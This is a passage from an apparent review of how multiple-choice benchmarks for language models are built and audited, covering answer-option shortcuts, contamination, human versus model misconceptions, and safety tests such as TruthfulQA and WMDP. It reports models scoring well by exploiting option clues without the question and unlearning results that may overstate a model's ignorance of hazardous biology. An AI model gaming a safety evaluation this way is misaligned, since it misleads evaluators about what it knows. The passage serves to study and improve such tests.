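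BenchMarker tests whether models find the correct answer through a clue in the options or by inferring the missing question. It has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A judge compares each guess with the real question. An item counts as having a clue only if the models chose the correct answer and failed to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, the models were 83% accurate from the options alone, but only 6% of items remained after BenchMarker excluded those whose question the models had inferred.

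Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, conclude that a model's success without the stem does not always mean the test is flawed. They studied models that reason before answering. Reasoning improved accuracy in about half of the cases where the models saw only the options, and the length of the reasoning made little difference. They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful to how the models decided, and found that it included reconstructing the missing question.

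That conclusion seems right, but the drop from 83% to 6% probably overcorrects. TruthfulQA has been public for years, and BenchMarker's search found 47% of the sampled items online. A model that has memorized an item will reconstruct its question well, which is little evidence that the test is sound. The prompt also asked for the answer first and the question second, so a model could find the key through a shortcut and then write a question to fit it.

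BenchMarker's judges also predicted "convergence cues" in 76% of TruthfulQA items, meaning that the key combines elements that recur in the distractors. If "snow" appears in two options and nothing else is repeated, a canny test-taker will look at those two first. The 76% is hard to reconcile with only 6% of items having a usable clue. The 6% is best treated as a lower limit and the 83% as an upper limit, since the 83% includes lucky guesses and honest inference.

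Clues may also matter less in ordinary testing than choices-only scores suggest. Ten models were about 77% accurate both on the items that BenchMarker flagged for clues and on the rest, although items with a useful clue should be easier.

A builder can avoid much of the dispute by writing two stems for the same options, with a different key for each. In the recycling example, the second stem might ask which item to return to a pharmacy. A model given only the options gets the same input for both stems, so any fixed choice will be wrong for at least one.

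### Writing faults

BenchMarker checks 19 rules, which come from a 2006 study of nursing exams.

| What the rules concern | Rules |
|---|---|
| Stem | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem; leave out unnecessary information; avoid "not" and "except"; avoid blanks to fill in |
| Choice of options | Have exactly one best answer; make every distractor plausible; avoid "all of the above", "none of the above" and combinations such as "A and B"; put numbers in ascending order |
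| Wording | Be clear; avoid absolute terms; avoid vague terms |
| Clues to the key | Match the grammar of stem and options; keep options similar in length; don't repeat words from the stem in the key; avoid logical cues; avoid convergence cues |

The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The average item broke 5% to 12% of the rules in the four benchmarks drawn from student exams, and 18% to 42% in the other eight. Nursing educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. By that standard, every HellaSwag item is unacceptable, as are 64% of MMLU items and 25% of SAT items.

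Many of the worst benchmarks used crowd workers to write or build whole items. When laypeople are used only to supply wrong answers, an expert then edits what they wrote, so those benchmarks are not evidence against this method. Of the eight benchmarks that did not come from exams, SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from models, broke the fewest rules.

Some of the rules also matter less for models than for students. An item could be sound even if its numbers are out of order and it includes "none of the above", because shuffling the options protects against position bias and "none of the above" can be there to test whether a model will reject every option.

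The faults seem to affect scores. The ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the faulty items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. But removing the same number of items at random moved each of them one place in the same direction, so the faults may account for only half of each shift. With the faulty items removed, Gemini led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

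Repairs can introduce new faults. GoldenSwag, a revised version of HellaSwag, has fewer items with several correct answers (4%, down from 18%) but more with mismatched grammar (79%, up from 68%). MMLU-Pro's extra distractors had similar side effects. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to correct TruthfulQA items and told them which rules each item broke, about two-thirds of the items still broke at least two rules, and more than half acquired a new fault. Edited items therefore need to go through all the checks again.

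### Items already online

An item can pass every other check and still measure memory if it was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Since developers rarely publish that data, BenchMarker searches the web for the stem and key together and uses GPT-5 to check whether the results contain the same item, rather than just an explanation of the topic.

The search found 45% of the MMLU items and 39% of the ARC items, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. Apart from TruthfulQA, it found 6% or less of the items in each benchmark that did not come from exams. Exam questions are better written, but students have already copied them all over the web.

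On MMLU, models averaged 85% on the items that the search found and 75% on the others. The models may have memorized the items found, or those items may be relatively easy because they are the standard questions that people put on flashcards. Removing the contaminated items from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models, perhaps because the models had all seen much the same pages.

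A low rate doesn't prove that an item is unseen. When GPT-5 reported finding an item, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people could find. HellaSwag's rate was 0%, even though the whole benchmark has been available for download since 2019.

Wrong keys can also help detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answer sheet will reproduce keys that a model competent in the subject should reject. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the keys that their method had flagged on tests of chatbot replies, compared with 38% for similar models. Training on related data or tuning the model to the benchmark could also explain this, so the result justifies investigation but does not prove contamination. A builder who finds wrong keys could still remove those items from the score and keep them as a check for contamination.

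The safest items are new and private. Collecting wrong answers from the public makes items hard to keep private, because hundreds of strangers see each stem before the benchmark exists, and some will paste it into a chatbot. Supervising the respondents also reduces that risk.

### Dropping the options

Several of these faults disappear if the test has no options. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model decides whether the reply matches a reference answer. The builder writes no distractors, so none can be implausible, be accidentally correct or give away the correct answer, and the dispute over choices-only scores no longer matters.

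A model that grades replies needs the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues report that without it, the model's verdicts agreed poorly with human grading, as did multiple-choice results. Several models' rankings changed significantly when answer matching replaced multiple choice, so a benchmark builder can't assume that the two methods would rank models the same way.

Answer matching takes more compute than reading off a letter, since every reply needs a second model call, but the second model only has to compare two short answers. It will also make mistakes. Suppose it rejects 2% of correct replies and accepts 2% of wrong ones. If the true difference between two models is 10 points, their measured scores will differ by 9.6. With random guessing among four options, the same gap would shrink to 7.5. A slightly unreliable grader can therefore distort the gap less than lucky guesses do, provided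 that its errors affect all models equally. A grader that favours replies phrased like its own would bias the comparison.

Dropping the options doesn't fix every problem. A wrong reference answer does as much harm as a wrong key, and an ambiguous stem may become worse because the options no longer show what the writer had in mind. A builder also can't delete the options from every existing item. "Which of these best describes..." makes no sense without them, and some questions have too many acceptable answers for a single reference.

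There are also good reasons to keep the options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, who favour free responses for most purposes, still see a use for multiple choice in testing reading comprehension and the ability to judge or rank given answers. Options also make errors easy to count. If a thousand replies explain the seasons in a thousand ways, somebody has to decide which express the same misconception, whereas a test writer who uses distractors does that sorting in advance. However, test-takers may pick a belief they would never have produced themselves, as seems to have happened in Birenbaum and Tatsuoka's fractions test.

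A builder who keeps the options can at least discourage guessing by letting models decline to answer and telling them in advance that wrong answers lose points. Under the usual correction for guessing, a wrong answer to a four-option question loses a third of a point, so a model that is 40% sure of its answer still gains 0.2 points on average by giving it. The rule therefore rewards partial knowledge as long as the model can judge its own confidence. Educational testers have rarely used such penalties, partly because they make students anxious.

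Free responses graded by answer matching are now the better default for ranking models on questions with short, definite answers. Options are worth writing when the test measures the ability to choose, or when the distractors represent errors that the builder wants to count. Running a sample of items in both formats is an easy way to check the decision. If a model chooses "energy" from the list but writes "waves" without it, its multiple-choice mark depended on the options, and "waves" could become a new distractor.

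## Whether human misconceptions mislead language models

Distractors based on human errors belong in an AI benchmark only if language models make the same errors. Many students believe that summer is hotter than winter because the Earth is closer to the Sun, but a model that has learned the correct explanation will reject that answer.

### Reasons to expect shared errors, and reasons to doubt them

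Language models might be expected to share human misconceptions mainly because they learn from text that people wrote, mistakes included. If enough forum posts explain summer by the Earth's distance from the Sun, a model trained on them may well repeat the explanation. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence of this from Wheeler and Scherr, who found that a chatbot's wrong answers to physics questions often resembled students' misconceptions.

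But how often a belief appears in print is a poor guide to how many people hold it. Zotos and colleagues mention a 2012 finding that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", presumably because nobody needs to be told that bananas are yellow. Mistakes that come naturally to people may be just as rare in writing. Famous mistakes appear in print, but often next to a correction, so a model can learn the misconception and the right answer from the same page.

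Models also go wrong in ways that have little to do with what people believe. They misread diagrams, take a word in the wrong technical sense, slip in long calculations and favour options in certain positions. And the strongest models know most of the textbook misconceptions. (TruthfulQA comes up in "Misconceptions and wrong answers in safety tests".)

### Models' choices compared with students' choices

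*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice items with records of how many students had chosen each option. Models tended to give higher probabilities to the distractors that more students chose, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37.

When the models saw all the options together, they chose the distractor most popular with students in 49% to 59% of their errors. When the researchers scored each option on its own, the figure was 39% to 44%. Choosing at random among the three distractors would give 33%.

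A match of 49% to 59% is fairly ordinary by student standards, because students who get an item wrong don't all choose the most common error either. If students' errors on an item split 55%, 30% and 15%, only 55% of the students who got it wrong chose the most common error. But a match doesn't prove a shared belief, because students and models can both misread a distractor that differs from the key by one word without believing anything false.

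Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 18 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 549 reading, history and economics items from a US national assessment and 504 reading items from Cambridge exams for learners of English. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the probabilities.

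Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, while students spread their choices. Säuberli and colleagues therefore flattened each model's probabilities until they matched the students' choices as closely as possible. They used the same data for fitting and testing, which favoured the models. They compared the models with a baseline that gives the key the same fixed probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models clearly beat this baseline, and only on the easiest group of Cambridge items. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that large models are good at finding the key but bad at predicting which wrong options attract people.

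The comparison doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion, because the baseline test doesn't isolate the effect of the distractors. The invented example below shows why.

| Option | Students | Baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Distractor A | 30% | 16.7% | 12% |
| Distractor B | 15% | 16.7% | 6% |
| Distractor C | 5% | 16.7% | 2% |
| Distance from students' choices | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

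The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Säuberli and colleagues used. It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The model has the distractors in the right proportions (6 to 3 to 1) but still scores worse than the baseline, because it overestimates how many students know the answer. Flattening corrects such overconfidence on average, but not on every item. Models could therefore contain some information about which distractors tempt people and still score worse than the baseline.

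The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 accounts for only about 8% to 14% of the variation in students' choices. That is enough for a model's errors to fall on the popular distractor more often than chance, but far too little to predict how many students will choose each option. Both papers also found that small models make many more mistakes than large ones but are no more like students, so a test builder can't get human-like errors simply by using a worse model.

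Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested 42 models on 793 items from the same Cambridge collection. The correlation between models' and students' choices of distractors was 0.315, in the same range as before. They also compared how well each distractor separated weak test-takers from strong ones, and on this measure the correlation between models and students was only 0.086.

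The correlation was somewhat higher for whole items. Chen and colleagues compared each item's discrimination among models with its discrimination among real students, and found a correlation of 0.231 among items at the same level of English. Noise in the estimates probably lowered both correlations. Even so, a benchmark builder can't assume that an item that separates good readers from poor ones will also separate strong models from weak ones. Asking models to answer as low, middling or high-proficiency learners did not reliably reproduce the differences between real students.

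### Concept inventories

Concept inventories allow a closer look because each distractor represents a known misconception. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o a large collection of physics inventories in 35 languages, as images of the printed pages. In every subject except laboratory skills, it outscored the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course. It did worse on items that required interpreting a picture. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) reports a similar weakness with pictures and also reports that the model's wrong answers clustered on particular distractors.

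The well-known inventories have circulated for years, so models may have seen them in training. Tufino and colleagues avoided this by using a 21-item inventory on relative motion that had never been online. They gave each item 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

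The table shows the four items on which the most students chose the same wrong option, followed by three items on which at least one model failed badly. Each cell gives the most common wrong option and its share of all answers.

| Item | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B, 43% | no errors | no errors | B, 13% |
| 20 | A, 42% | B, 3% | B, 87% | B, 47% |
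| 11 | C, 40% | no errors | no errors | no errors |
| 9 | A, 38% | no errors | no errors | no errors |
| 4 | B, 9% | C, 7% | C, 40% | C, 100% |
| 15 | A, 30% | no errors | no errors | E, 93% |
| 16 | C, 24% | D, 27% | D, 43% | A, 70% |

The distractors that misled the most students rarely misled the models. Across the whole inventory, there were 20 cases in which a model made at least one error on an item. In seven of them, the model's most common error was also the students' most common error, which is about what random choice would produce. In ten cases, a model chose the same wrong option in more than a quarter of its runs, and none of those options was the students' most common error.

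The models' written reasoning suggests why. In item 4, a boat travels along a river while a drone flies from one bank to the other, and test-takers compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat and from a bridge. The drone flies at right angles to the boat, so it must look faster from the boat. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that the comparison was impossible without knowing the speeds. It had misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly along the river, in which case its answer would have been correct. About 84% of the students got the item right.

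Another failure came from the word "comoving" in the English translation of item 1, which has a specialised meaning in relativity that the Italian original lacks. GPT-5.2 got the item wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of students had answered correctly. After the researchers changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time.

GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off in the main test. With reasoning on, its physics errors, which were the ones most like misconceptions, largely disappeared. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on an item about a pendulum in free fall, and from 43% to over 90% on one about orbits. Its accuracy on item 4 stayed near zero because more reasoning didn't help it read the drawing correctly.

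An inventory with fewer drawings might have shown more overlap, which could explain part of the gap between these results and the 49% to 59% in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*. In the larger study, large and small models matched students about equally well, which gives little support to the idea that stronger models no longer make the common human errors, only odd ones. But on roughly half of the inventory's items, all three models were right in nearly every run, so the students' misconceptions rarely if ever misled them on those items, with or without a drawing.

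### Errors that models share with each other

Models' errors resemble each other's more clearly than they resemble people's. Säuberli and colleagues found this when they compared how confident each model was in the right answers with how many students chose them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas errors of human forecasters usually correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. (The human range comes from earlier research on other questions.)

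Kim and colleagues provide the broadest figures for multiple-choice tests. Besides the 71 models described earlier, they analysed 349 open models on about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same distractor 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choice.

Shared errors limit what a group of models can correct by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 98.4% of the items were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

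Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate agreement between related models from agreement on distractors that mislead most models. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks. They calculated how often each pair of models should give the same wrong answer, given how often each was wrong and how strongly the other 36 models converged on the same errors. They then scored the pair's actual agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than expected and 1 means the most possible. Average scores for groups of model pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17.

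Those numbers are small, which is good news for people who write distractors. They suggest that much of the agreement comes from wrong answers that attract models in general, and not only from closely related models making the same mistakes. Some of the remaining excess agreement may not come from relatedness either, because the calculation uses each model's overall error rate, even though hard questions are hard for most models.

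### Free responses from weaker models

If some wrong answers attract models in general, a builder could collect them the same way as with people, but have weaker models answer the stems. The mathematics problems in Land and Bikel's audit already have distractors of this kind.

Models are a cheaper source of wrong answers than people, and they answer every question. Using them also avoids the risk that human workers will secretly use a chatbot. Models can make mistakes that no person would think of, such as treating "comoving" as a term from relativity. The builder also knows how strong each model is, unlike with anonymous crowd workers, so an error that is common among weak models and disappears among stronger ones can be identified as a promising distractor before the pilot.

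The weakest models are probably not the best choice, though. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that uses two models' accuracies to predict how often they make the same error on MMLU. The table shows its predictions for models from different companies, where "strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above or below the average accuracy.

| Pair | Predicted agreement when both are wrong |
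|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 58% |
| Two weak models | 52% |

A strong model's errors therefore predict another strong model's errors better than a weak model's do. Part of the difference may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both know the right answer will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Still, a test builder who wants distractors for the best current models should collect errors from slightly weaker models, and use much weaker ones only if the slightly weaker models make too few mistakes.

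As with models used to select items, the builder should leave the models that supplied the errors out of the ranking and draw them from a varied group. Tieman and Markou offer a rough way of choosing such a group. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' free-text answers had in common, and found that pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.22, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning).

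An expert still has to check that none of the collected answers is right, and a language model is a poor substitute. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

For a test that ranks models, slightly weaker models seem to be a better source of wrong answers than people who have not learned the subject. The evidence is indirect, because it shows that models make similar errors but not that distractors based on those errors are better at separating stronger models from weaker ones. People are still the obvious source for testing whether a model shares human misconceptions, which a developer of tutoring software might want to know.

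### The nearest direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared how language models answer the same stems when the distractors come from naive respondents, from experts and from models. A few comparisons cover part of the question.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It presents a benchmark about short videos of young children and the adults around them. One type of question asks what happened as a consequence of someone's action, and offers a correct answer, one distractor written by an expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. Because both kinds of distractor appear in the same item, differences between stems can't explain any difference in how often models choose each kind.

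Seventeen models gave 15,012 answers to 896 such questions, and 7,645 of those answers were wrong. The expert-written distractor drew 22.1% of the errors, less than the third expected if all three distractors were equally attractive, while the two model-written distractors drew about 39% each. The expert-written distractor's share was nearly the same for Qwen models (21.0%), which are related to the model that wrote the other two, as for the rest (22.9%), so there was little sign that related models were better at rejecting the model-written distractors.

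Some of the model-written distractors may have been correct answers, but this seems unlikely to explain much of why they drew more errors than the expert's. Expert raters who watched the videos chose the key 94% of the time on a sample of 108 of these questions. A difference in style is harder to rule out. Some models that saw no video still got about half of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording alone must have helped them eliminate options. If the wording made the expert's distractor easier to eliminate, it would have drawn fewer errors however good the idea behind it was.

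The result also doesn't show that the model-written distractors were better. Huynh and colleagues counted how many errors each option attracted, but didn't measure whether those errors came from weaker models. An option can attract many test-takers and still be bad at separating stronger ones from weaker ones, as with the near-synonyms in the German vocabulary test.

In *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 solved 71% of the mathematics questions when the distractors were model-written and 72.5% when they were human-written. A gap of 1.5 points on one model shows little except that the model-written distractors weren't obviously useless. The MMLU comparison by Byun and Choi, described earlier, doesn't settle the question either, because their models differed so much in ability.

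### An experiment to compare the sources

A direct test would take the same 200 stems and write four versions of each, with three distractors per version.

| Version | Source of the distractors |
|---|---|
| Naive respondents | Commonest wrong answers from supervised people who see no options |
| Experts | Distractors that specialists write from experience |
| Strong model | Distractors that a leading model writes when given the stem and key |
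| Weaker models | Commonest wrong answers from weaker models that see no options |

The stems should work as free-response questions and come from several subjects. Many people hold specific false beliefs about physics but may hold none about a subject like contract law, so a result from one kind of subject might not apply to the other. The choice of strong model probably matters less, since Zotos and colleagues found that distractors from different models resemble each other and differ from human-written ones.

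One editor, who doesn't know the sources, should give all the distractors the same style and length. Experts then see the key and all twelve distractors for a stem in one shuffled, unlabeled list and mark every option they could defend as correct. The researchers should replace each marked distractor with the next candidate from the same source. They should also count these replacements, because a source that produces many accidental right answers takes more work to use. Huynh and colleagues did not count them. If two sources supply the same distractor, it should stay in both versions, because removing duplicates would make the sources look more different than they are.

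Because models retain no memory between runs, every model on the panel can answer all four versions. The panel should exclude models that wrote or supplied distractors, as well as closely related models. Each model first answers the stem as a free response, then answers the four multiple-choice versions in separate runs, with the order of the options rotated.

The main outcome is discrimination, measured as the correlation between choosing the key and a separate measure of ability, such as the panel's free-response scores on other questions in the same subjects. If the researchers used the total score on each version instead, each set of distractors would affect the score used to judge it. They should also report the share of correct answers, because a large difference in difficulty between versions can by itself change the correlation.

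Comparing a model's multiple-choice answers with its free responses shows whether the distractors match mistakes that models make. When a free response is wrong, the researchers check whether the same error appears among the options and whether the model then chooses it. Suppose a model writes that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A multiple-choice version can record this error only if it includes that explanation as an option. Otherwise the model has to choose something else, and its choice will be misleading.

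The last outcome is whether a chosen distractor predicts the same error on a new item. In *The Imitation Game for Educational AI*, Sonkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose such a test for students but report no data. In their example, a student works out 1 + 2 × 3 + 4. The answer is 11, but a student who calculates strictly from left to right gets 13, and one who does the additions first gets 21. The new question is 3 + 4 × 3 + 7. The answer is 22, and the same two mistakes give 28 and 70. If the student who answered 13 now chooses 28, the first error probably came from a faulty method rather than a slip.

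In Sonkar and colleagues' proposal, students first give a free response, and an expert and an AI system then predict their next mistake. A study comparing distractors would use a multiple-choice answer as the first response instead. It would also need a baseline, because 28 might be the most common error whatever a model chose first. If 60% of the models that chose 13 later choose 28, and so do 60% of those that chose 21, knowing the first choice would not help predict the second. Writing a matching second item takes work, so this part of the study could use perhaps 50 of the stems.

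### How many stems and models it needs

Suppose the difference in discrimination between the two versions for each stem has a standard deviation of 0.25 across stems. That is plausible for a panel of 40 models, because sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of up to roughly 0.21 at a correlation of about 0.3, and real variation between stems would add to it.

With 200 stems, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25 ÷ √200, or about 0.018. A true gain of 0.05 is then 2.8 standard errors, which an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time.

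That calculation covers a single comparison. Comparing naive respondents with each of the other three sources requires a stricter significance threshold, and the usual correction lowers the chance of detecting each gain to about 67%. Raising it back to 80% would take about 260 stems.

Error from the choice of models is harder to reduce, because the same models answer every stem. If they happen to share an unusual weakness for one type of distractor, the error affects all 200 stems, and adding more won't average it out. If the choice of models adds a standard error of 0.015, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 in a single comparison drops from 80% to about 58%. The researchers should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling models as well as stems, treating closely related models as one.

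Most of the expense would be in collecting human answers. At 100 genuine answers per stem, 200 stems need 20,000 free responses, or 1,000 people answering 20 questions each under supervision. A team without that budget could start with 50 stems, enough to detect a gain of 0.10 with the same 80% power, again before allowing for the panel.

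## Misconceptions and wrong answers in safety tests

Safety researchers have been testing language models with human misconceptions since 2021. The best-known of these tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat popular myths. Other safety tests measure whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In those tests, a faulty distractor can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

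### How Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to find what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. For example, a model may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because it has learned its training text well. By contrast, a model that gets 1,241 × 123 wrong hasn't learned enough, and a larger one should do better.

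TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which its researchers wrote themselves in two batches. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

The true answers came from Wikipedia or another source. For the false ones, they also searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about the subject. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, the searches turned up claims that it is frozen, in suspended animation, or buried under Disneyland. (It was cremated.)

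In the main test, models answered in their own words, and Lin and colleagues judged the replies. In the multiple-choice version, a program measured the probability the model gave each true and false answer separately.

### Why larger models did worse

The table shows how four sizes of GPT-3 did when answering in their own words.

| Parameters | True answers | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|
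| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

A prompt warning against common myths raised the largest model's share of true answers to 58%, the best result for any model. A person with internet access scored 94%.

The first column exaggerates the decline because it counts uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" as true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model gave a description of a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, which gives no credit for vague replies. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored about 12 points below a much smaller related model, and no model scored clearly above chance.

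More than half the questions were chosen partly because the largest GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, which also put that model at a disadvantage. On the 380 questions chosen without this filter, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. On the full set it fell from 0.33 to 0.21, so the filter accounts for only part of the decline.

Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to remove the myth. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops instead, it answered that they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions. This is good evidence that the myths, not the style of the questions, caused the wrong answers to the original questions.

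The pattern resembles the dips in Sadler's astronomy data, where better students did worse because they had learned something false. It also faded in a similar way. Models trained to be helpful and honest soon began to improve with size, and by 2025 even models without that training seemed to do so. But the cause was partly different, because some developers were training their models to be truthful.

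### Shortcuts and the two-option version

Testers later began showing models all the options at once, with one true answer and four or five false ones. This made it possible to pick the true answer by comparing the options. If Disney's body were in suspended animation, it would presumably be frozen too, so a test-taker who knows that only one option is correct can be suspicious of both. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision procedure could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. (TurnTrout is the researcher Alex Turner.)

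Some of these clues are hard to avoid in a test of myths. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A myth usually claims that something happens, so the true answer is often that it doesn't. A test built from popular beliefs will have this problem unless some of its stems are about surprising things that are true.

In January 2025, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with two options per question in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. For each question, they chose by hand the false answer that best expressed the misconception, and matched it to the true answer in format and length where they could. Models scored similarly on both versions, though nearly all did somewhat better on the new one. The creators took the similar scores as a sign that models had not been exploiting the old version's extra options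 much.

That inference is weak, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the new version. With five options it would score 60%, or about 67% if it could always eliminate two of the false ones by comparing them. A model that exploits the options in this way would therefore still score higher on the new version. Chandak and colleagues later found that models could game the two-option version too. However, as explained earlier for choices-only tests, a model can also succeed without the stem by working out what the question must have been.

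The strongest model in the 2025 comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since, so scores have little room left to improve. Lin and colleagues estimated that between 2% and 6% of their judgements were open to dispute, so a two-point gap between leading models is almost no evidence of which is more truthful. Scores also now tend to rise with general ability, which makes the test less useful as a separate measure of safety.

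### What TruthfulQA shows about distractors

TruthfulQA shows that language models can favor wrong answers based on popular myths, and that for a while larger models did so more often. This is direct evidence for using misconceptions as distractors in tests of whether a model repeats them. It also shows how quickly such distractors can become less effective once developers know about them.

TruthfulQA doesn't show that wrong answers from naive respondents are better than those from experts. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions and chose the myths themselves, and they kept many questions because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly. They didn't measure how many people believe each myth. The one person who provided the human baseline gave false answers to only 6% of 250 questions, but could use the web. Lin and colleagues also didn't test the same questions with ordinary invented distractors,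 so the scores can't show whether famous myths mislead models more than other plausible falsehoods do.

Some of this would be easy to fix. The questions already work without answer choices, so a researcher could put them to supervised respondents and check whether the common wrong answers match the ones from web searches. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford data release, already has item-by-item results for 150 models, but they record only whether each answer was right, not which myth a model chose.

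### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure knowledge that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Publishing questions about the dangerous steps would spread dangerous information, so Li and colleagues asked about related knowledge, such as the background a person would need first. Specialists wrote 4,157 four-option questions at a cost of over $200,000, or about $50 each, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

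Li and colleagues describe in detail how they chose topics and removed sensitive material, but give no procedure for writing the wrong answers. This omission matters because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*. This is probably because specialists qualify the correct answer carefully and write shorter wrong ones.

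O'Brien and colleagues were training models on text from which they had removed dangerous biology, and needed a reliable test of whether the models were ignorant of it. They gave three other models the test's answer options without the questions. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 biology items. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items, leaving 868.

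| Training data | All items | The 405 removed items | The 868 kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Difference | 12.9 points | 24.2 points | 8.5 points |

They take the high scores in the third column as confirmation that the removed items contain shortcuts. The 49% supports this, since a model that had read very little of the relevant biology still got nearly half of these items right. But the last row is evidence against it. If a model could answer the removed items without knowing any biology, filtering the biology out of its training data should have made little difference, yet it made almost three times as much difference on these items as on the ones they kept.

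Many of the 405 items were therefore probably testing knowledge after all. A model with knowledge of the subject can pick out the one true statement in a list without the question. Removing the items gives a cleaner estimate of the score a model would get without that knowledge, but it also makes the test much less able to distinguish models that have the knowledge from those that don't. Rewriting the distractors would have been better, though it would have taken more of experts' time.

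O'Brien and colleagues also had models rate each answer without seeing the others. They had to drop 197 questions that only make sense with the options in view. The filtered models then scored at about chance, so at least part of the remaining 35% in the table probably came from comparing options.

One of their failed experiments suggests how misleading weak distractors can be. They trained some models on documents containing deliberately wrong biology, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up on clues in the options.

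Li and colleagues had used their own test to measure a different safeguard, called unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It reduced one model's score on the biology questions from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Yet a model that knew no biology but could still read and compare options ought to score well above 31%, judging by the 46% for the longest answer. The low score may mean that unlearning had left the model unable to handle the topic sensibly at all, which is different from making it ignorant. (O'Brien and colleagues used a later, smaller set of biology items, so the comparison is rough.)

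### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems that come up in a virology laboratory. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the answers are meant to be impossible to find online.

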